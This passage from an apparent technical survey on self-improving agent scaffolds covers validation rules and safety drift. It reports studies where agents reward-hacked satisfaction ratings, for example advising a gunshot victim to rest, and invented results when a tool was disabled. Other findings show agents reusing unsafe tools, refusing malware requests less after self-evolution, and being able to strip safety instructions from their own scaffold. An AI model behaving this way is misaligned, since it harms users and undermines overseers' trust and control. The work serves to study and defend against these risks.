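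#### Measurement error and the performance ceiling

In practice, the developer has to estimate L, Z and δ from a limited number of runs. The proposed validation rule therefore subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated gain and adds allowances to the possible loss. Suppose the required L is 0.05, δ is 0.04 and the estimated failure rate is 0.3, with possible errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The guaranteed gain falls from 0.022 to

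0.05 − 0.01 − (0.7 + 0.02) × (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.004.

If the error limits hold at every step, the guaranteed gains from successive updates add up. The developer has to collect new reference data after each update to keep the limits valid.

The rule also has a performance ceiling. When the estimates stay within their error limits, it can approve an update only if

J(old) < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where ε combines the measurement errors. If reward is simply success or failure, δ is 0.04 and ε is 0.03, the ceiling is a success rate of about 93%. An agent above that level has too few failures left for their repair to cover the full loss that the rule allows for.

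This limit comes from the validation rule, and better agents may still exist. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that replaces the full allowance with an estimate of the candidate's actual losses on previously solved tasks. It can approve improvements above the original ceiling, but the remaining gains are small and need many runs to detect. At a fixed failure rate, the worst-case number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the agent's average reward and 1.

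An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, shows how much evidence such rules require. Cai and colleagues generated 288 changes to a scaffold and set a target of L at least 0.05 and δ at most 0.50. Depending on how the changes were generated, between 26% and 39% of them appeared to meet the target on separate audit tasks. The validation rule, which used 48 tasks, approved only two changes. Further runs on the audit tasks supported a gain of at least 5.6 percentage points for one of the rejected changes.

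The target was too loose to guarantee an overall improvement. With L = 0.05 and δ = 0.50, the lower bound is positive only if the old agent fails more than 90% of its tasks. So the experiment shows that a cautious rule can miss good edits, but doesn't test whether meeting the theory's condition leads to reliable gains in practice.

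## Safety properties that the score does not measure

A scaffold can do well on new tasks and still behave worse in situations that those tasks don't include. Suppose a search improves how well a coding agent handles bug reports. None of the reports includes a request for malware, so the score doesn't measure whether the agent would still refuse to write it. *Drift in an unscored property* is a change, during a search, in a trait that the score doesn't measure.

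The Price equation separates two ways that a safety property can change when the score does not measure it. Let z be the share of malware requests that a variant refuses. If z is unrelated to the score, it changes only through chance and the proposer's edits. If the habits that raise the score also make the agent refuse less, the covariance between z and the score is negative, and selection pushes z down. For example, an instruction to finish every task without asking questions might help the agent fix more bugs but also lead it to finish tasks that it should have declined.

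Unlike reward hacking, drift can occur when the score is accurate. An agent whose refusals have drifted may have fixed every bug it gets credit for. Scoring bug fixes more accurately wouldn't reveal the drift, and the tampering audit by Wang and colleagues would probably miss it too. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists drift and reward hacking as separate risks: an agent that edits its own scaffold may remove the safety restrictions written there, or it may bypass the task during evaluation.

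Ordinary abilities can also decline. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), a workflow that evolved on complex tasks got worse at simple tasks it had already mastered.

### Refusals before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. It reports such changes when agents trained their own weights and when the weights stayed fixed and only memory, tools or workflow changed.

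Three of their experiments measured refusals on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. In the first, SE-Agent, a coding agent, worked on 50 SWE-bench problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then added these strategies to the prompt and sent the RedCode-Gen requests. The second experiment used the memory system of another agent framework, AgentNet, and the third used AFlow, which searches over workflows. All figures are percentages.

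| What changed | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's notes | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4 | 54.4 | 0.6 | 20.6 |
| AgentNet's memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 75.0 |
| AFlow's workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3 | 5.6 | 54.4 | 83.1 |

SE-Agent's success rate on the 50 problems also rose, from 46% to 60%. In a quarter of the malware cases, it neither refused nor produced a successful attack, presumably because its code was incomplete or wrong. Refusals therefore fell by more than working malware rose.

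The notes may not explain the whole drop. Before the search, the prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterward, the prompt also included an invitation to learn from earlier successful software projects, which could encourage the model to treat a malware request as one more project. In the table, the two experiments with Qwen2.5-72B started from refusal rates ten points apart, before either agent had changed, which suggests how much the setup matters.

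### Memories that please the rating

Shao and colleagues also tested whether an agent can learn from stored experience to please whoever rates it at the expense of the user or the company. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of three successful and three failed interactions, followed by a new request.

In one medical case, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction rating of at least 90 out of 100. The memory listed a 99% success rate for reassuring people and a 1% success rate for sending them to an emergency room, because patients with false alarms had left angry reviews. When the new user had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest, steady breathing and water, citing these rates. In a customer-service case, a user asked about the exchange policy and the agent issued a refund, because refunds had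 the best ratings.

None of the seven models gave an unsafe answer without the memories. With them, unsafe answers in one run ranged from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 of 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across the models, customer service had the most unsafe answers, 63 out of 70, and finance had the fewest, 22. Shao and colleagues think obvious danger or illegality triggers a model's safety training more strongly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 told a gunshot victim to call emergency services and said the low ratings must have come from milder cases.

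This is reward hacking more than drift, since the agent raises the rating that defines success. The researchers also wrote the misleading memories themselves, so the cases show only what models do with such a memory. There is less evidence on whether an agent would build one up on its own. In a simulated service desk running on Qwen2.5-72B, the unsafe rate on ten test questions was stable until it jumped at round 60, shortly after the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulated customers may have made such lessons easy to learn, since under one published prompt, the customer gives a high rating only if a sales agent lies about what a drone can do.

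In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and then disabled the tool. They compared agents with and without Memento's case memory, using the roughly 1,300 plans that its developers released. GPT-4.1 invented a result in 60% of the tasks without the memory and 70% with it. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, the rate was 63.3% without the memory and 73.3% with it. Each increase is three tasks, so chance could explain either one.

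### Reused and borrowed tools

An agent that saves its own tools can reuse a tool in a situation the tool wasn't built for. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but risky. For example, the archive might contain a file path that overwrites system files.

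Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. In about half of these failures the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical and later chose it to update one settings file on a live system, even though the tool would have deleted every other settings file there.

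These rates have no baseline. An agent that wrote new code for the second task instead of reusing a saved tool might have made the same mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that saved tools are often unsafe, but not that saving them makes an agent less safe.

The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked models to package the projects as tools. The most careful model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.3%. These rates show how poorly the models inspected outside code when no search had changed them.

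### An ensemble step that prefers the fullest answer

The AFlow experiment is the clearest case of selection by score. AFlow started from a single model call and searched for 20 iterations on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In the winning workflow, the model makes three independent attempts at a problem, then compares them and picks one. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while the share of malware requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

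Nothing in the workflow looks dangerous, but when one request described a program for sending spam from hijacked computers, the ensemble step selected an attempt with working code for contacting the control server. The other two attempts only simulated the contact. The step selected the working version because it matched the description most closely. Selecting the most complete answer also helps on ordinary programming problems.

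Extra attempts alone could explain much of the fall in refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the ensemble step never chose a refusal when another answer was available, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time. The measured rate was 5.6%. Real refusals probably cluster on the same requests, so something else may have contributed. Still, the calculation shows how a change that makes an agent more reliable can also make it more likely to carry out harmful requests. The evidence comes from one search with one model.

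### Experience from harmless tasks

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more systematically, using seven frozen models and two existing memory systems. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed set of past tasks and then stops. ReasoningBank keeps adding lessons after each new task, from failures as well as successes.

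The agents first collected experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. They then received harmful requests, with the three most relevant notes from that experience in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents received notes from Agent Workflow Memory. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test web agents, and SafeAgentBench tests household agents.

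| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Average of all seven | 47.1 → 59.0 | 48.8 → 52.2 | 22.5 → 30.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of the individual increases are small enough to be chance, but a rise in all 21 is not. With ReasoningBank, the rate rose early and stayed high. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to over 55% and did not recover. Retrieving more notes at a time also made agents less safe.

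To find out why, annotators read cases in which a safe response became unsafe once the notes were present. They attributed most of these cases to notes about how to carry out actions, which rarely cover when to stop. One household agent, asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, cited notes about activating objects and breaking tasks into steps, and then planned the whole sequence.

In other cases, the notes helped the model produce a plan in the required format, which it had previously failed to do. On SafeAgentBench, annotators gave this as the main cause in 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model. The agent had been safe in these cases only because it was incompetent, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in ability.

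#### Adding harmful requests

A deployed agent will also receive harmful requests and may store how it responded. Zhao and colleagues added notes from 50 harmful tasks to the notes from harmless ones, and controlled what the added notes recorded. When they recorded only harmful tasks the agent had carried out, later harmful requests succeeded more and more often. Including notes of refusals largely prevented this increase, even when notes of completed harmful tasks were also present.

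Agents that read the refusal notes completed fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as over-refusal, the rejection of acceptable requests. In an outer loop that scores only success on harmless tasks, stores with refusal notes would score lower. The loop would therefore tend to eliminate the notes that keep the agent safe, though nobody appears to have run that search.

### Accumulation or selection

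Apart from AFlow, these experiments provide little evidence about selection. The test for selection on memory requires that later scores affect which notes persist. In most of the memory experiments, the agent wrote notes and read them back, but later results did not determine which notes survived. The simulated service desk comes closer, because the agent saw past ratings and repeated the actions that had earned high ones. In the other memory experiments, the loss of safety falls under the Price equation's editing term, because the notes themselves changed the agent's behavior and would have done so without any competition between them.

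The content of the notes affects how often harmful requests succeed far more than their length does. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing the notes and padding the system instructions to the same length. Averaged over five models, harmful requests on BrowserART succeeded 41.2% of the time without notes or padding, 53.4% with notes from ReasoningBank and 42.6% with padding. On SafeAgentBench, the figures were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%.

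That control can't show whether selection makes the content worse. To measure this, researchers could run three versions of an agent with the same frozen model and the same proposer:

- The first version has no memory.
- The second keeps notes at random.
- The third keeps notes according to the scores of later tasks that used them.

The second and third stores should match in the number and length of their notes. Suppose the three versions refused 95%, 75% and 60% of harmful requests. Accumulating notes would then account for 20 points of the loss and selection for the other 15. If the last two versions refused equally often, selection would have added nothing to the loss. Each version would need several independent runs.

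A simpler check for workflows would be to send the malware requests to every workflow in AFlow's search tree, including the ones it didn't select. If workflows with higher coding scores refused less often, that would be direct evidence of the negative covariance that lets selection erode refusals.

### Telling the agent to be careful

Shao and colleagues tried to reverse the changes with short instructions. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as a reference and decide independently. For the AFlow workflow, they added an instruction to the ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions.

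| Measure | Originally | After the change | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware requests refused, SE-Agent | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Unsafe answers that pleased the rating | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Malware requests refused, AFlow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

In each case, the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost safety. But the memory instruction did not visibly reduce performance, since SE-Agent still solved 60% of the 50 SWE-bench problems.

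Telling models to check outside projects for safety before packaging them worked much better. Refusals of the malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly a third still got through, and weaker models improved less. Shao and colleagues don't report how often the same instruction made models refuse clean projects, so some of the improvement could come from models refusing more projects of every kind. They also recommend scanning every new tool for vulnerabilities and having a model check it again before each reuse, but they haven't tested this.

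If the search continues, the proposer can also edit a safety instruction inside the scaffold. If the instruction lowers the task score, the search will select variants without it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* therefore recommends keeping safeguards outside the part that the agent can modify. Developers who notice drift can also restore the old notes and code, but doing so removes the improvements too.

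### Putting safety into the score

A search can also measure safety and select for it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests adding safety evaluations to the benchmark so that each new agent has to pass them before it produces the next one. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) searched for scaffolds that did well on both safety and capability. They report that scores on safety benchmarks improved by 79.4% on average, while capability stayed the same or improved.

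How the search combines the two measures makes a difference. Yu and colleagues compared several rules in their search for scaffolds that write working and secure code. These are the percentages of the 30 search tasks on which the code worked, was secure, or both:

| How the search treats security | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Ignores it | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
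| Requires a minimum level | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Adds it to functionality with a weight | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Leaving security out of the score did not clearly reduce it here. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks from two benchmarks, security fell by 3.4 points (one task) and 7.1 points (two tasks), which is too little to establish drift. Requiring a minimum level of security also achieved little, probably because the search does not reward further improvement once a scaffold reaches that level.

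Harmony Harness keeps several scaffolds, each the best for a different balance between the two goals. For goal weights λ, it prefers the scaffold with the smallest value of

g = max over goals j of λⱼ |zⱼ* − fⱼ|,

where fⱼ is the scaffold's result on goal j and zⱼ* is the best result so far. Suppose the best results are 80 for functionality and 90 for security. Scaffold A scores 80 and 65, and scaffold B scores 68 and 75. A has the higher sum, 145 against 143. With equal weights of one half, however, A's largest weighted shortfall is 12.5 and B's is 7.5, so this rule prefers B. A large weakness in security can't hide behind good functionality. Harmony Harness also changes how the search edits and assembles scaffolds, so the formula doesn't deserve all the credit for the result.

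Yu and colleagues took a scaffold evolved on one benchmark and ran it on 357 programming tasks from another. Security rose by 15.5 points and functionality fell by 2.0. The loss in functionality was small, but most programming customers want secure code anyway. Refusal may conflict more with task success, because refusing a request always means not completing it. Zhao and colleagues' results with refusal notes suggest that it does.

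Including a safety property in the score can replace drift with reward hacking, because the search then optimizes the safety score itself. In Yu and colleagues' earlier case, for example, the scaffold had perfect security scores but insecure code. If a score counts only refusals, an agent can maximize it by refusing everything. The safety tests therefore need both held-out requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

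A safety check that compares each variant only with its parent can also miss small losses. Suppose an agent refuses 95% of 160 harmful requests, and its refusal rate falls by two points in each round. The standard error of the difference between two such measurements is about 2.4 points, so each loss is hard to distinguish from noise. After ten rounds, the agent refuses only 75%. Comparing every variant with the original scaffold would reveal the decline, because a 20-point gap is more than five standard errors.

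*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of fixed reference but optimizes the agent's instructions separately for each request. The system makes one ordinary attempt and six revised ones, then discards any that score lower than the first on safety or task performance. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark, this improved both measures for all three models tested. Drift can't build up because no revision carries over to the next request, but every request takes seven full runs.
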